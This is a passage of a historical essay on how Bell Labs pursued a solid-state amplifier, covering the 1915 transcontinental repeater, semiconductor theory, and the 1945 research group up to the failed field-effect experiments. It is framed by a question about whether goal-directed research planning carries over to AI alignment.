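# The Bell Labs solid-state program and the transistor: basic research aimed at a stated goal, and what it suggests for AI alignment

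## The telephone amplifier, the relay and the physics of semiconductors before 1936

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research and development arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network. In 1945 Mervin Kelly, one of the laboratory's executives, set up a group there for basic research on solids, hoping to replace the network's vacuum tubes and mechanical relays. Within three years the group had two designs for a transistor, the small solid amplifier on which nearly all later electronics is based. People often describe this as deliberate planning, in which the laboratory knew what device it wanted, worked out what physics the device required, and then did that physics. Some researchers hope to proceed the same way in AI alignment, the work of making even highly capable AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Did Bell Labs in fact reason back from a device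 to the physics it needed, and if so, does the method carry over to alignment?

This method is called backchaining. Researchers start from an end goal and choose their work by asking, step by step, what they must know or build first. For example, a team that wants a vaccine may see that it must learn which part of the virus antibodies attach to, and so begin by mapping the shape of one viral protein. People choose curiosity-driven research for what it may reveal, with no particular use in mind, as when an astronomer photographs an empty-looking patch of sky to find out what is there.

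AT&T's engineers had worked backward from a goal once before the transistor, from 1909 to 1915. That goal was also an amplifier, and they left enough memos for a reader to follow their reasoning.

### Amplifiers, relays and the triode

A telephone turns a voice into a varying electric current, which fades as it travels along the wire. Hoddeson's *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs* traces the growth of the longest lines from about two miles in 1876 (Boston to Cambridge) to 900 miles in 1892 (New York to Chicago) and 2,100 miles in 1911 (New York to Denver). The Denver line depended on loading coils, which engineers inserted every eight miles or so to cut the losses. Coils add no power, so to go farther the company needed an amplifier, a device that draws on a battery or other supply to produce an output signal with more power than its input signal. Telephone engineers called an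 amplifier on a line a repeater.

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. A small current in the coil pulls on a piece of iron, which moves metal contacts to open or close a second circuit. Telephone exchanges used relays, millions of them according to a history column in IEEE-USA InSight, to connect one caller's line to another's. In both a relay and an amplifier, a weak current controls a stronger one, though a relay only turns it on or off while an amplifier varies it by degrees. So an amplifier with no moving parts might also make a good switch.

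The network came to depend on the triode, a vacuum tube amplifier with three working parts. A hot filament, like the one in a light bulb, gives off electrons, and a metal plate, which a battery keeps at a positive voltage, attracts them. With only these two parts the tube is a diode, in which current flows in one direction only because electrons can cross from filament to plate but not back. The third part, the grid, sits between the other two so that electrons must pass through it. A negative voltage on the grid holds electrons back and a positive one speeds them across. Hoddeson (2002), in *The Transistor*, compares the grid to a faucet. A faint voice signal on the grid makes the much larger current to the plate rise and fall in step with it.

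### The transcontinental line, 1909 to 1915

Lee de Forest, an American inventor, made the first triode in 1906–07 and called it the audion. For years wireless operators used it only to detect telegraph signals. AT&T came to it indirectly.

The most detailed account, Shaw's *Conquest of Distance by Wire Telephony* (1944), begins in the winter of 1908–09, when businessmen planning a world's fair in San Francisco pressed Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, for a telephone connection to the East. Vail told them the company would try, though its best lines could then carry speech less than half the distance.

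In a memo of December 1910, Frank Jewett, the engineer responsible for transmission, worked out what a coast-to-coast line would require. Without repeaters, it would need copper wire weighing 774 pounds to the mile, with insulators and loading coils of types that did not yet exist. With repeaters, the company could simply extend the lighter wire already hanging between New York and Denver. AT&T had a repeater in which the diaphragm of a telephone receiver drove a carbon microphone. But because the diaphragm had weight, it resonated in the middle of the voice range, and the repeater distorted speech badly on lines with loading coils. A good repeater would need a moving part with practically no inertia, and the only candidate Jewett could see was a stream of electrons. By Hoddeson's account, electron physics was beyond anyone then at the company, so Jewett concluded that it should hire physicists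 who knew the subject.

Jewett turned to Robert Millikan, an old friend from his student days who had been studying electrons at the University of Chicago for about ten years. Millikan later told the story in a radio address, which appears beside an AT&T employee's account of the same events in Millikan and Ballard (1931), *Report of Historical Committee*. Jewett asked him for a few young researchers and, in another of Millikan's recollections, proposed to "assign to them the sole task of developing the telephone repeater." Millikan sent Harold Arnold, who started work in January 1911. That spring the company founded its first research branch, and Jewett's chief approved a plan for engineers to improve the mechanical repeater, look for new kinds of repeater in what Jewett called molecular physics, design circuits that could amplify in both directions without howling, and even out the electrical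 irregularities of the lines.

Up to this point the case is a very clear example of backchaining, but the next part is less so. Arnold first worked on a tube of glowing mercury vapor rather than the triode. In this tube, a magnet carrying the voice current swung the stream of vapor from side to side between two electrodes. It amplified, but it was hard to start and keep running, and the company never put it into commercial service. Then, at the end of October 1912, de Forest came to New York to sell the rights to the audion because his own company needed money.

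The audion amplified speech well at low volume, but at the levels of a real telephone line it filled with blue haze and stopped working properly. When Arnold saw it on November 1, he immediately explained that the current was breaking gas left in the tube into charged particles, and that the cure was a much better vacuum. Edwin Colpitts, who headed the research branch, wondered whether electrons would leave the filament without gas around it, but Arnold was sure they would. In December he worked out how the current *I* in a gas-free tube should depend on the plate voltage *V* (*I* ∝ *V*^3/2), and some of his measurements fitted this formula closely. A new kind of pump produced the vacuum, and in 1913 an oxide-coated filament, which gave off more electrons and lasted longer, made the audion a dependable product.

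The line opened to the public on January 25, 1915. According to Shaw, the wires and apparatus lost 60 decibels over 3,359 miles, and six repeaters restored 40. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so a hundredth of the power that left New York reached San Francisco, whereas only a millionth would have without the repeaters.

Jewett's backward reasoning seems to have helped AT&T a great deal, because it meant the company had someone on hand who could see at once what was wrong with the audion. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled on a long patent fight over the high-vacuum tube and held that the improvement was not an invention. Ballard attributes the ruling in large part to how directly Arnold had reached the improvement, though Ballard worked for AT&T, which had wanted that result. But Jewett's reasoning did not lead anyone to the audion. The tube had been around for about six years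 before the company examined it, and Shaw reports "considerable chagrin" there that nobody had looked at it sooner.

Electrons were also less indispensable than Jewett had supposed. The engineers who kept working on the mechanical repeater improved it so much that it carried the transcontinental service for a few days in January 1915, fairly well, though not as well as the tubes. Irving Langmuir of General Electric, who was working on X-ray tubes and power rectifiers, arrived at substantially the same high-vacuum tube at about the same time. *The Origin and Development of Radiotelephony* (Espenschied, 1937) describes both Langmuir's work and Arnold's. Espenschied was a Bell engineer with good reason to credit his own company's planning, but he thought the field had advanced so far by about 1912 that somebody was almost bound to solve the problem of sending speech by radio, which depended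 on the same tube.

### The trouble with tubes and relays

The triode made long-distance telephony practical, but its filament had to be hot to give off a useful number of electrons. Each tube therefore drew heating power whenever it was on, and eventually burned out.

Kelly knew this better than most. He too had trained under Millikan, and he ran the vacuum-tube department at Bell Labs from 1928 into the mid-1930s. Pierce (1975), in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, credits Kelly's group with raising the life of repeater tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000, or from six weeks of continuous use to about nine years. The transcontinental line had six repeaters, each with separate amplifiers for the two directions, so it needed at least twelve tubes. If each tube lasted 1,000 hours, one of the twelve would fail every three or four days on average. At 80,000 hours, one would fail about every nine months.

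That is an enormous improvement, but tubes still needed heat. They also remained large, expensive, fragile and rather noisy. Relays were inherently slow because a magnet has to move a piece of metal across a gap every time the switch opens or closes. Kelly came to believe that these limits would eventually hold the telephone system back, and from 1936, as director of research, he could act on that belief.

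### Electrons, holes and Wilson's theory

The materials that eventually replaced both devices had puzzled physicists for a century. In 1833 Michael Faraday found that silver sulfide conducts electricity better when it is warm, whereas metals conduct worse. Silver sulfide is a semiconductor, a material whose conductivity depends strongly on temperature and on traces of other elements. Silicon, germanium and copper oxide are semiconductors too. The Bell physicists Pearson and Brattain, in *History of Semiconductor Research* (1955), date the discovery of rectification to 1874, when experimenters noticed that some contacts pass current more easily in one direction than in the other. Early radio sets used rectification to detect signals. A thin wire called a "cat's whisker" touched a crystal, and the contact let through only one half of the alternating signal. Around 1915 the vacuum tube replaced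 the crystal. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962), an economist's study of the transistor, attributes this largely to the fact that engineers knew how a tube rectified and so could see how to improve it, which they could not do with a crystal.

To learn what carried the current in these materials, physicists used the Hall effect. A magnetic field pushes moving charges toward one side of a sample, and the voltage that builds up across the sample reveals whether the charges are positive or negative. Zinc oxide gave a negative sign, as it should if electrons carry the current. Copper oxide gave a positive one. Stranger still, its positive charges moved about as easily as electrons, far too easily to be whole atoms. The same measurements let physicists split the conductivity σ into parts:

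σ = *e n μ*

Here *e* is the charge of an electron, *n* is the number of carriers per unit volume, and *μ*, the mobility, is how readily they drift under an applied voltage. A metal has about one carrier per atom at any temperature. A semiconductor at room temperature might have one per thousand atoms or one per hundred million, depending on the sample, and the number rises steeply with temperature.

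In 1931 A. H. Wilson published a theory that accounted for all this. An electron in a crystal behaves as a wave, and the regularly spaced atoms block waves of certain frequencies, so electrons cannot have the corresponding energies. The permitted energies form bands with gaps between them, and each band has room for only so many electrons. To carry current, an electron has to pick up a little energy, so it needs an empty level to move into. In a cold, pure semiconductor the electrons exactly fill one band and the next is empty, so the crystal does not conduct. Heat lifts a few electrons across the gap into the empty band, where they are free to move.

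The vacancies they leave behind can move as well. When a nearby electron drops into a vacancy, the vacancy shifts to the place that electron came from, much as an empty theater seat travels left along a row when people shift over to the right one at a time. Physicists call such a vacancy a hole. It behaves like a positive charge, and it explains the puzzling sign in copper oxide. If *n* is now the number of electrons and *p* the number of holes, then to a good approximation

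*n p* ∝ exp(−*E*/*kT*)

where *E* is the width of the gap, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. In a pure crystal *n* and *p* are equal, so each grows as exp(−*E*/2*kT*), which is the steep climb with heat that experimenters had measured.

Impurities account for the differences between samples. Silicon and germanium atoms have four outer electrons and use all four to bond with their neighbors. Phosphorus and arsenic atoms have five, so in a silicon crystal each has a spare electron, which a little heat sets free. Physicists call such an atom a donor. Boron and aluminum atoms have only three. Each takes an electron from a neighboring bond, leaving a mobile hole, and is called an acceptor. Adding these elements on purpose is called doping, and a few atoms per million make a large difference. A crystal is n-type, for negative, if electrons carry most of the current, and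 p-type if holes do. These names came from Bell Labs' work on silicon some years later, and Wilson did not use them. Where the two types meet inside one crystal, they form a p-n junction, which rectifies. A battery with its positive end on the p side drives holes and electrons toward each other across the boundary, and current flows. Reversing the battery pulls both away from the boundary, leaving a layer with almost no carriers.

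An n-type crystal still contains a few holes, and a p-type crystal a few electrons. These are called minority carriers, and the more plentiful kind are called majority carriers. For a given material, the product *n p* depends only on temperature, so doping that makes electrons a thousand times more common makes holes a thousand times rarer. The electrons then outnumber the holes by a million to one, which helps explain why physicists left the holes out.

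Ignoring minority carriers was a mistake, because the transistor depends on them. Nelson remarks that scientists in the field knew, or should have known from Wilson's theory, that every semiconductor contains both electrons and holes. The Soviet physicist J. Frenkel needed both to explain a voltage that appears between the lit and unlit parts of a piece of copper oxide, and B. Davydov, also a Soviet physicist, later gave minority carriers a role in rectification. Hardly anyone took up this work. Pearson and Brattain, who included themselves among those who had missed the point, thought it took about fifteen years for physicists to understand the full meaning of Wilson's paper.

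This complicates the simple version of the Bell story. A physicist listing in 1936 what had to be understood to build a solid amplifier would surely have included rectification, but very probably not minority carriers.

### A crystal with a grid in it

Physicists of the 1930s did have an analogy. A tube diode and a crystal rectifier both pass current one way, and adding a grid to a tube diode lets it amplify, so perhaps adding something like a grid to a crystal rectifier would let it amplify too. Pearson and Brattain recalled the comparison between the two diodes as fairly obvious to anyone working on semiconductors, and many people went on to think of adding a grid.

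A vacuum tube has empty space for a grid, but a crystal rectifier works in a layer about a ten-thousandth of a centimeter thick, and nobody knew how to put a grid inside it. R. Hilsch and R. W. Pohl avoided the problem by using alkali halides, crystals of the same family as table salt, in which they could make the layer about a centimeter thick. Their grid worked, which showed that a solid triode was possible in principle. But the device could only follow signals up to about one cycle per second, and even the narrow band of speech on the first transcontinental line ran from 350 to 1,250 cycles per second.

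At Bell Labs, Joseph Becker tried to embed a wire mesh in the oxide layer of a copper-oxide rectifier. Raymond Sears, who worked with Becker, remembered that he and Brattain objected: "You've got to understand how things work." In 1910 Jewett had got that kind of understanding by hiring one of Millikan's students, but no one yet had it for semiconductors. Rectification happens at the surface where the crystal meets the metal, but as late as 1935 some investigators still believed it happened throughout the body of the crystal.

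## 1936 to 1945: from Kelly's wish for a solid amplifier to a research group

Kelly came to agree with Sears and Brattain. The historian Hoddeson reports that Kelly showed interest in a solid amplifier in the early 1930s, while still running the tube department, and became convinced that the way to get one was to understand the basic physics of solids. By the middle of the decade he wanted a new kind of team, in which physicists, chemists and metallurgists would study that physics together. Oliver Buckley, the director of research before Kelly, may have had the idea first. Richard Bozorth, who worked on magnetic materials at the laboratory, remembered that he did.

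Much of the evidence for what Kelly wanted before the war comes from colleagues' recollections decades later, when they knew the work had led to the transistor. So it helps to look at what he had people do.

### Shockley and the study group

In 1936, his first year as director of research, Kelly hired William Shockley, a theoretical physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Shockley's adviser there, John Slater, headed one of the two main US centers for teaching solid-state physics, the physics of crystals and other solids. The other was Princeton, where John Bardeen studied under Eugene Wigner.

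Hoddeson thinks Kelly probably hired Shockley with his new team in mind, but Kelly did not set him to work on an amplifier. Shockley began with vacuum tubes and then joined a small group under Harvey Fletcher, an acoustics expert. Foster Nix, another member, recalled that their instructions were "You do whatever you please." Nix studied alloys, and got Shockley interested in how the different kinds of atom in an alloy arrange themselves. Dean Wooldridge's work included magnetic sound recording and television. In 1939 Kelly hired James Fisk, a friend of Shockley's from MIT, and the two of them spent several months on uranium. In *James Fisk* (1976), an interview with Hoddeson, Fisk explained that Jewett, who was advising the government, wanted to know whether ordinary uranium would make a bomb. They soon found that it would not, but in the process they worked out how to build a nuclear reactor.

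If Kelly had reasoned back from an amplifier to a list of problems, he was not handing out the problems.

This freedom had limits. Around 1936 Becker and Brattain were ready for the laboratory's magazine to describe their copper oxide research, but Buckley was wary of publishing too soon, and the article did not come out until 1941. Brattain told both this story and the next to Weiner (1974), in *Walter Brattain*. In about 1940 Fletcher suggested that Brattain take a more senior and better-paid job elsewhere in the laboratory, but Brattain said he wanted to stay a research physicist. Kelly called him in to argue, and Brattain answered that if he could not do research at Bell Labs he would find another employer. He stayed and kept doing research.

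Meanwhile the younger physicists were teaching themselves the quantum theory of solids, on which Wilson had based his account of semiconductors. The theory was so new that many of the staff had never studied it. Some of these physicists had begun during the Depression, when the laboratory cut the working week to four days and people used the spare time to read or take courses at Columbia University. In 1931 Brattain spent about five weeks at a summer school in Michigan, where Arnold Sommerfeld lectured on electrons in metals. He then lectured on the subject to about twenty colleagues, including some executives.

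In 1936 Shockley and Nix organized a study group, with Kelly's approval. It met every week for more than four years and worked through the new books on solids by Nevill Mott and others. Brattain, Bozorth and Wooldridge belonged to it, and Fisk joined in 1939. A later book by Hoddeson describes a similar group meeting from the early 1930s, so this one may have grown out of earlier reading. Stanley Morgan, a chemist who watched from the outside, told Hoddeson (1975, *Stanley Morgan*) that nobody in management had asked for the group and that its members had decided for themselves that they needed the theory.

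The study group prepared its members well for the postwar program. When Kelly set up three groups for basic physics in 1945, he chose Shockley, Fisk and Wooldridge from the study group to head them, with Morgan as Shockley's partner. But the study group prepared people to work on solids in general, and its members applied the theory to magnets, insulators and alloys as well as to semiconductors.

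### Trying for an amplifier directly

Bell Labs began studying copper oxide before Kelly was in charge. In the late 1920s M. B. Long, who recruited for the laboratory, heard a talk on copper-oxide rectifiers and came away with a couple of samples. They behaved so much like vacuum tubes that he thought somebody ought to find out how they worked, and he was furious to learn that the company had turned down the patent rights. His complaints reached Arnold, the physicist who had improved the audion and by then directed research. Arnold gave the problem to Becker, and Long chose the physicist Brattain to help Becker.

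Becker and Brattain first looked for where in the device rectification happened. They found that the current through the interior of the oxide was proportional to the voltage in either direction, as in an ordinary wire, so the material itself did not pass current more easily one way than the other. Rectification therefore had to happen at a surface. They traced it to the boundary with the copper on which the oxide had grown and, in selenium, the other material that manufacturers used, to the boundary with the metal contact added afterward.

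The work soon had a practical result. A rectifier needs a second contact that does not rectify, and Brattain found he could make a good one by lightly sandblasting the oxide and then letting silver or gold vapor settle on it in a vacuum. By 1937 the laboratory had treated about 10,000 pieces this way and was preparing to move the equipment to a factory.

Toward the end of the decade, Mott in England and Walter Schottky in Germany explained rectification by a barrier, a hill in electrical energy that forms where the metal meets the semiconductor. A voltage in one direction lowers the hill for carriers coming from the semiconductor, so many of them get over it. A voltage in the other direction raises it. Carriers coming from the metal face a hill of roughly the same height either way, so only a small current leaks back. In May 1940 Brattain reported that the laboratory had a qualitative picture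 of this kind. When he and Becker got a result worth publishing, they usually found that Schottky had already published it.

Copper oxide itself was the obstacle to further progress. Its conductivity depended on how many copper atoms were missing from the crystal, and a shortage of even a few parts in ten million changed it. Nobody could measure so small a shortage, so nobody could make copper oxide to a specification or properly compare a sample with the theory.

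Shockley tried to build an amplifier out of oxidized copper around 1939. Wooldridge, who shared a laboratory with him, remembered that Shockley took a piece of copper screen that had weathered outdoors for years and arranged two wires so that they barely touched the green oxide on either side. The metal of the screen was supposed to work like the grid in a vacuum tube. Wooldridge thought the attempt was "orders of magnitude away from anything that would work," although it did have the three parts of a transistor.

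Shockley then asked Brattain for a proper version. Brattain, who had already heard the idea from Becker, laughed because he still knew of no way to put a screen inside the very thin layer where rectification happens. But he thought a solid amplifier was so important that he offered to build whatever Shockley could specify. They tried it and saw no amplification.

Before the war, the wish for an amplifier steered some work toward copying the vacuum tube, because it was the only amplifier people knew, and the copies failed. Research into how copper oxide worked got much further, though it was also limited by a bad material.

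### Silicon, germanium and radar

The better material, silicon, came from work on radio detectors. In the 1930s radio engineers were moving to higher and higher frequencies, where ordinary vacuum tubes performed poorly. Russell Ohl, an engineer at the company's radio laboratory in Holmdel, New Jersey, realized that old crystal sets still worked at those frequencies. He bought some from secondhand shops and tested more than a hundred materials. Silicon was the best but erratic. The detector's wire had to touch a "hot spot" on the surface, and some spots passed current in the opposite direction from others.

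Ohl suspected impurities and asked the company's metallurgists for purer silicon. Jack Scaff and Henry Theurer melted silicon and let it cool into ingots. In 1940 Ohl noticed that one sample produced a remarkably large voltage when he shone a flashlight on it. The sample contained a boundary between two kinds of silicon.

It was a p-n junction, the first made in silicon. The metallurgists found that silicon with a trace of phosphorus, arsenic or antimony passed current to a metal contact only when the silicon was negative, and that silicon with a trace of boron or aluminum did so only when it was positive. They called these n-type and p-type, respectively. According to Nelson, they chose the names before anyone understood the difference and could as easily have reversed them, which would have been confusing later, when negative charges turned out to carry most of the current in n-type silicon.

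Kelly called a meeting in his office, where Ohl demonstrated the sample to Becker and Brattain, who were regarded as the semiconductor experts. Brattain had never seen an effect even a hundredth as large in ordinary room light, and half suspected a practical joke. Hoddeson writes that Kelly saw the effect as a possible key to the solid amplifier.

When light strikes Ohl's silicon junction, it frees electrons and holes. The electric field at the junction pulls the freed holes out of the n-type side and the freed electrons out of the p-type side, producing the voltage. The carriers that cross are therefore minority carriers, which physicists were leaving out of their theories and on which the transistor would depend. Hoddeson thinks that further study of the junction might have led to an amplifier at that time, but Ohl turned to other problems because of the war.

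Wartime spending also paid for a great deal of semiconductor research. Radar used frequencies that the tubes of the time could not amplify well, so the receiver first had to convert the echo to a lower frequency, and a crystal rectifier was the best device for this. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, the center of American radar research, drew on groups at Bell Labs, Purdue University, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Metallurgists learned to purify silicon and germanium and then add measured traces of other elements. The Purdue group used very pure germanium to make a rectifier that let unusually little current through in the wrong direction. Theorists studied rectification, and the groups shared their reports.

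Silicon and germanium have a large advantage over copper oxide because they are elements. A compound can have slightly the wrong proportions throughout, whereas the only flaws a silicon crystal can have are impurities and atoms out of place. Once metallurgists could control the impurities, a physicist could ask for a sample and know fairly well what was in it.

Shockley, Brattain and Bardeen had little to do with this. Shockley was on leave from Bell Labs, Brattain worked on magnetic detectors for submarines, and Bardeen spent four years at a navy laboratory on mines and torpedoes. The materials that the postwar program needed most came out of the effort to build a better radar receiver, not from working out what a telephone amplifier would require. Bell Labs might have reached pure germanium on its own, since Ohl and the metallurgists had made a start, but it would surely have taken longer.

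The radar work also gave Kelly a commercial worry. The reports had gone to companies that might compete with Bell after the war, such as General Electric, Westinghouse and Sylvania. Hoddeson (2002), in *Engineering for National Defense*, quotes Kelly writing in 1943 that this know-how was now available to "a large sector of the radio industry," and gives this as part of the reason he created the new department. Such competition was a reason to be strong in semiconductors generally, and it would have applied even if Kelly had never thought of a solid amplifier.

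### The 1945 reorganization

Accounts differ on who started the group. Hoddeson traces it to long discussions between Kelly and Buckley, now the laboratory's president, in the late 1930s and throughout the war. Morgan credited Kelly, and thought Fisk had probably helped. Nelson gives much of the credit to Shockley, who came back in the summer of 1945 believing that the laboratory should do much more on solids, and talked Kelly and others into it. But Kelly had wanted such a team for about ten years, and by Hoddeson's dates he already had formal approval for it in January 1945. Shockley probably had more influence on how much of the work would be on semiconductors, and on who would do it, than on the decision to form the group.

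Kelly asked Morgan to head the group jointly with Shockley, so that it would have a chemist in charge as well as a physicist. Kelly modeled the department partly on wartime laboratories like Los Alamos, which he had visited and where physicists, chemists and metallurgists had built the atomic bomb together. Fisk, who became assistant director of physical research, remembered deliberate decisions to hire the best theorists they could get and to put all the relevant disciplines in one team. Bardeen was the theorist they wanted most. Fisk had lived a few doors from him at Harvard, and Shockley knew him too.

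Morgan went over the organization chart of July 2, 1945 with Hoddeson. With the semiconductor subgroup, which filled up later that year, the solid-state group looked like this:

| Subject | Led by | What they studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnetism | Richard Bozorth | magnetic materials |
| Carbon and varistors | Frederick Goucher | carbon, and resistors whose resistance changes with the voltage |
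| Filters | Warren Mason | vibrating crystals, which can pick out one band of frequencies from a signal |
| Dielectrics | Stanley Morgan | insulating crystals |
| Semiconductors | William Shockley | silicon and germanium |

Shockley's subgroup had Bardeen as its second theorist, Brattain and Gerald Pearson as experimenters, the physical chemist Robert Gibney, the circuit expert Hilbert Moore and two technicians. Morgan and Shockley's joint leadership of the group was mostly a formality. Morgan said that they did not work closely together, and that he spent his time with the people working on crystals, filters and varistors.

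Nelson estimates the whole group's budget at roughly half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, and thinks fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. Bardeen's salary was $6,600, so most of the money must have gone to technicians, equipment, materials and overhead. The recruiters had told Bardeen to expect about fifty people. They may have been counting technicians, or the group may never have reached the planned size.

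Kelly set up two other basic research groups at the same time, under Fisk and Wooldridge. According to Morgan, both studied what electrons do inside vacuum tubes. So Kelly assigned some very good physicists to work on tubes while also creating a group that might one day make tubes obsolete.

The sources give different dates for the group's start. Hoddeson dates the formal authorization to January 1945, and Morgan thought Kelly had approached him early that year. PBS's web page *Solid State Science Takes Root at Bell* gives August. Nelson describes planning in the summer of 1945 and a program that started in 1946. Fisk remembered the reorganization as happening in 1946, and Bardeen, in his Nobel lecture (1956), dated the semiconductor research to early 1946. These dates are mostly consistent. Kelly got his approval in January and had a group on paper by July, but Bardeen didn't report for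 work until October 15 and Brattain joined toward the end of the year, so the semiconductor subgroup could hardly have been at full strength before 1946.

They also disagree about Kelly's job. Nelson calls him director of research, and PBS calls him president. Kelly had recently become executive vice president, and Buckley was president until 1951.

### Who had a target?

In a talk at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Huff (2000) said Bell Laboratories' goal was to bring solid-state devices into the telephone system to replace the vacuum-tube amplifier and the electromechanical relay. If that was the group's target, the practical result its research was meant to make possible, the case looks a lot like backchaining. But Huff was speaking more than fifty years after the events, and an organization's goal can mean what its managers hope for, what its documents authorize, or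 what its staff are trying to do.

Fisk told Hoddeson he thought Kelly had long felt that there must be some solid-state way to replace the telephone system's bulky, noisy relays. Shockley, he said, had always wanted to make an amplifier. But the team's objective, as Fisk remembered it, was to understand the fundamentals of solids, not to develop any particular device. Fisk was proud of having helped set that objective, so he may have made it sound tidier than it was.

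The evidence about Shockley is better. In the spring of 1945, before Bardeen accepted the job, Shockley sketched an amplifier in his notebook. In the design, an external electric field would control the current in a thin slab of silicon. A week after Bardeen arrived, Shockley asked him to check it.

The group's charter, its written authorization, seems to have been much broader. Bell Labs filed its research under numbered cases, and this one was Case 38139. (*The genesis of the transistor*, an internal history by Fletcher's assistant, Gorton, is filed as 38139-8.) Hoddeson describes the authorization as reflecting Kelly's prewar vision of a unified approach to all solid-state problems. Morgan agreed when she suggested to him that the document told the group to focus on the general properties of solids.

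Bardeen's letters from 1945 fit this. That spring he told the head of his old department at the University of Minnesota that the section would do fundamental research on semiconductors, magnetism, piezoelectricity (the voltage that some crystals produce under pressure) and related problems, while other groups handled the applications. He mentioned varistors and thermistors (resistors sensitive to voltage and to heat) but no amplifier. That summer, to persuade the navy to release him, he argued that semiconductors were becoming important in radar and in circuits that keep a standard frequency. Shockley and Fisk may not have told Bardeen, who was still an outsider, about an amplifier they hoped to patent, and he would have picked reasons the navy cared about. When Kelly offered him the job, he did tell Bardeen that the laboratory would keep an eye on practical uses in communications.

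Bell Labs had less reason to be discreet in its internal reports. Nelson, who had access to written laboratory records, found that the early project reports gave the purpose as advancing knowledge about semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers. A few sentences later, he says that the researchers had amplifiers, rectifiers and thermoelectric devices in mind as possible results, and that the reports listed "these devices" as examples. Read strictly, the two statements contradict each other. Most likely the reports named rectifiers and thermoelectric devices, and Nelson added the amplifier from what the scientists told him, but he may have been thinking of different reports. On either reading, the reports presented devices as examples and did not justify the research by any one of them.

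Nelson's account makes it partly plausible that everyone at the company knew the goal was an amplifier, even if its reports said "knowledge". Shockley firmly believed he could make one, his enthusiasm spread, and a good share of the subgroup's work went toward it. But Nelson also found that some of the scientists cared little about applications and that others doubted an amplifier was possible. He thinks the project appealed to the company because it might produce many different useful things, including better rectifiers, which seemed quite likely.

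In a 1949 letter to *The New York Times*, Buckley stated the official view that a director of research must never direct research, and that the goals of fundamental research are "goals of understanding." He was defending scientists' independence in public, after the transistor had made this policy look very good, so the letter is not strong evidence about 1945, though it does agree with the reports from that time.

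Kelly had wanted solid replacements for relays and tubes for years, and Shockley wanted a solid amplifier and had a design for one. But the group was authorized to seek knowledge of solids, and as a whole it never adopted the amplifier as its goal, although Shockley's part of it did so fairly soon.

Kelly reasoned backward from a device he wanted. He concluded that nobody could build it without understanding solids, and that he therefore needed theorists, chemists and metallurgists in one place. Jewett had reasoned in much the same way in 1910, but he went on to choose a specific mechanism, a stream of electrons, and gave Arnold one job, the repeater. Kelly specified only the subject, solids, and let the people he had hired decide what to find out about them. Bozorth kept studying magnets, which fulfilled the authorization as much as Shockley's work did. He refused to switch even when the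 laboratory was pulling people from all over the group to work on the transistor.

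## 1945 to 1947: the failed field-effect amplifier and the study of surfaces

Shockley wanted to make a solid amplifier partly because of Kelly. In a 1973 lecture, published the next year by the agency that is now NIST, Shockley recalled an "eloquent pep talk" from Kelly in 1937. Kelly told him that relays in telephone exchanges caused trouble and were expensive to maintain, and that electronics should be used in the exchanges as well as on the long-distance lines. In 1945, while Shockley was still on leave at the Pentagon, Kelly arranged for him to see a radio at Holmdel that had no vacuum tubes and used crystal detectors to amplify. The detectors had too many faults to be a promising basis for an amplifier, but they got Shockley thinking about the problem again. By April he had proposed a new design, according to *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997).

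### How the field effect should work

Shockley and Brattain had failed before the war because they could not put a grid inside a layer a ten-thousandth of a centimeter thick. The new design needed nothing inside the semiconductor. A current runs along a thin film of a semiconductor such as n-type silicon, and a metal plate lies parallel to the film, very close but not touching. A positive voltage on the plate draws extra electrons into the film. These electrons can move, so the film conducts better and the current rises. A negative voltage pushes electrons out, which reduces the current. Physicists call this change in conductivity the field effect. Almost no current crosses the gap, so a signal on the plate uses very little power but can control a much larger current, and the device should therefore amplify.

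Whether it does so in practice depends on how many electrons the plate can attract. An electric field *E* at right angles to a surface brings to each unit of area a number of electrons

*N* = ε₀*E*/*e*

where ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space (air is nearly the same) and *e* is the charge of an electron. The following figures are only an illustration, not Shockley's own. A field of 30,000 volts per centimeter, which is about as much as air can stand before it sparks, brings in about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ electrons per square centimeter. A film one micrometer thick, with 10¹⁴ free electrons per cubic centimeter, starts with 10¹⁰ under each square centimeter. The total therefore rises from 1.0 × 10¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10¹⁰. Conductivity is proportional to the number of carriers, so it should more than double.

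The film has to be thin and have few carriers of its own. Copper has so many free electrons that the same field would change the conductivity of an equally thin copper film by only about two parts in a billion. Purity matters a great deal even among semiconductors. The germanium Bardeen and Brattain used was about as pure as anyone could then make it, and it had 5 × 10¹⁴ electrons per cubic centimeter (*Physical Principles Involved in Transistor Action*, 1949). The same field would raise the conductivity of a film with that many carriers by only a third. Shockley could hardly have taken the design seriously without the materials from the radar work.

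Julius Lilienfeld had already patented amplifiers of this kind in the early 1930s, apparently without getting them to work. Bardeen's Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* (1956), credits Shockley with showing that such a device should be possible under the existing theory of semiconductors. This theoretical result mattered more than the design because it gave Shockley a definite number to compare with his measurements.

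### The missing effect

Gordon Teal, a chemist at the laboratory, had made thin films of silicon that seemed ideal for the purpose. Shockley tried them and saw no effect. On June 23, 1945, he wrote that any effect was at least 1,500 times smaller than he had calculated. At various times, he and four colleagues, including Ohl, tested more films of silicon and germanium, without useful results. Nelson reports that the change was sometimes even in the wrong direction.

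Nelson places these experiments in 1946 and 1947, but Shockley's dated note shows that the first failure came months before Bardeen arrived and before the semiconductor subgroup was complete. So the subgroup began with a device that should have worked and didn't, and a supervisor who very much wanted to know why, rather than with an open-ended charter to study solids. Shockley asked Bardeen to check the calculation, and on November 7, 1945, Bardeen recorded in his notebook that the formula was right.

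If the arithmetic was right, the theory behind it was wrong, or at least incomplete. Bardeen worked on the problem for about five months.

### Surface states

Shockley had assumed that all the electrons the plate attracted would be free to move, but in March 1946 Bardeen proposed that most of them were not.

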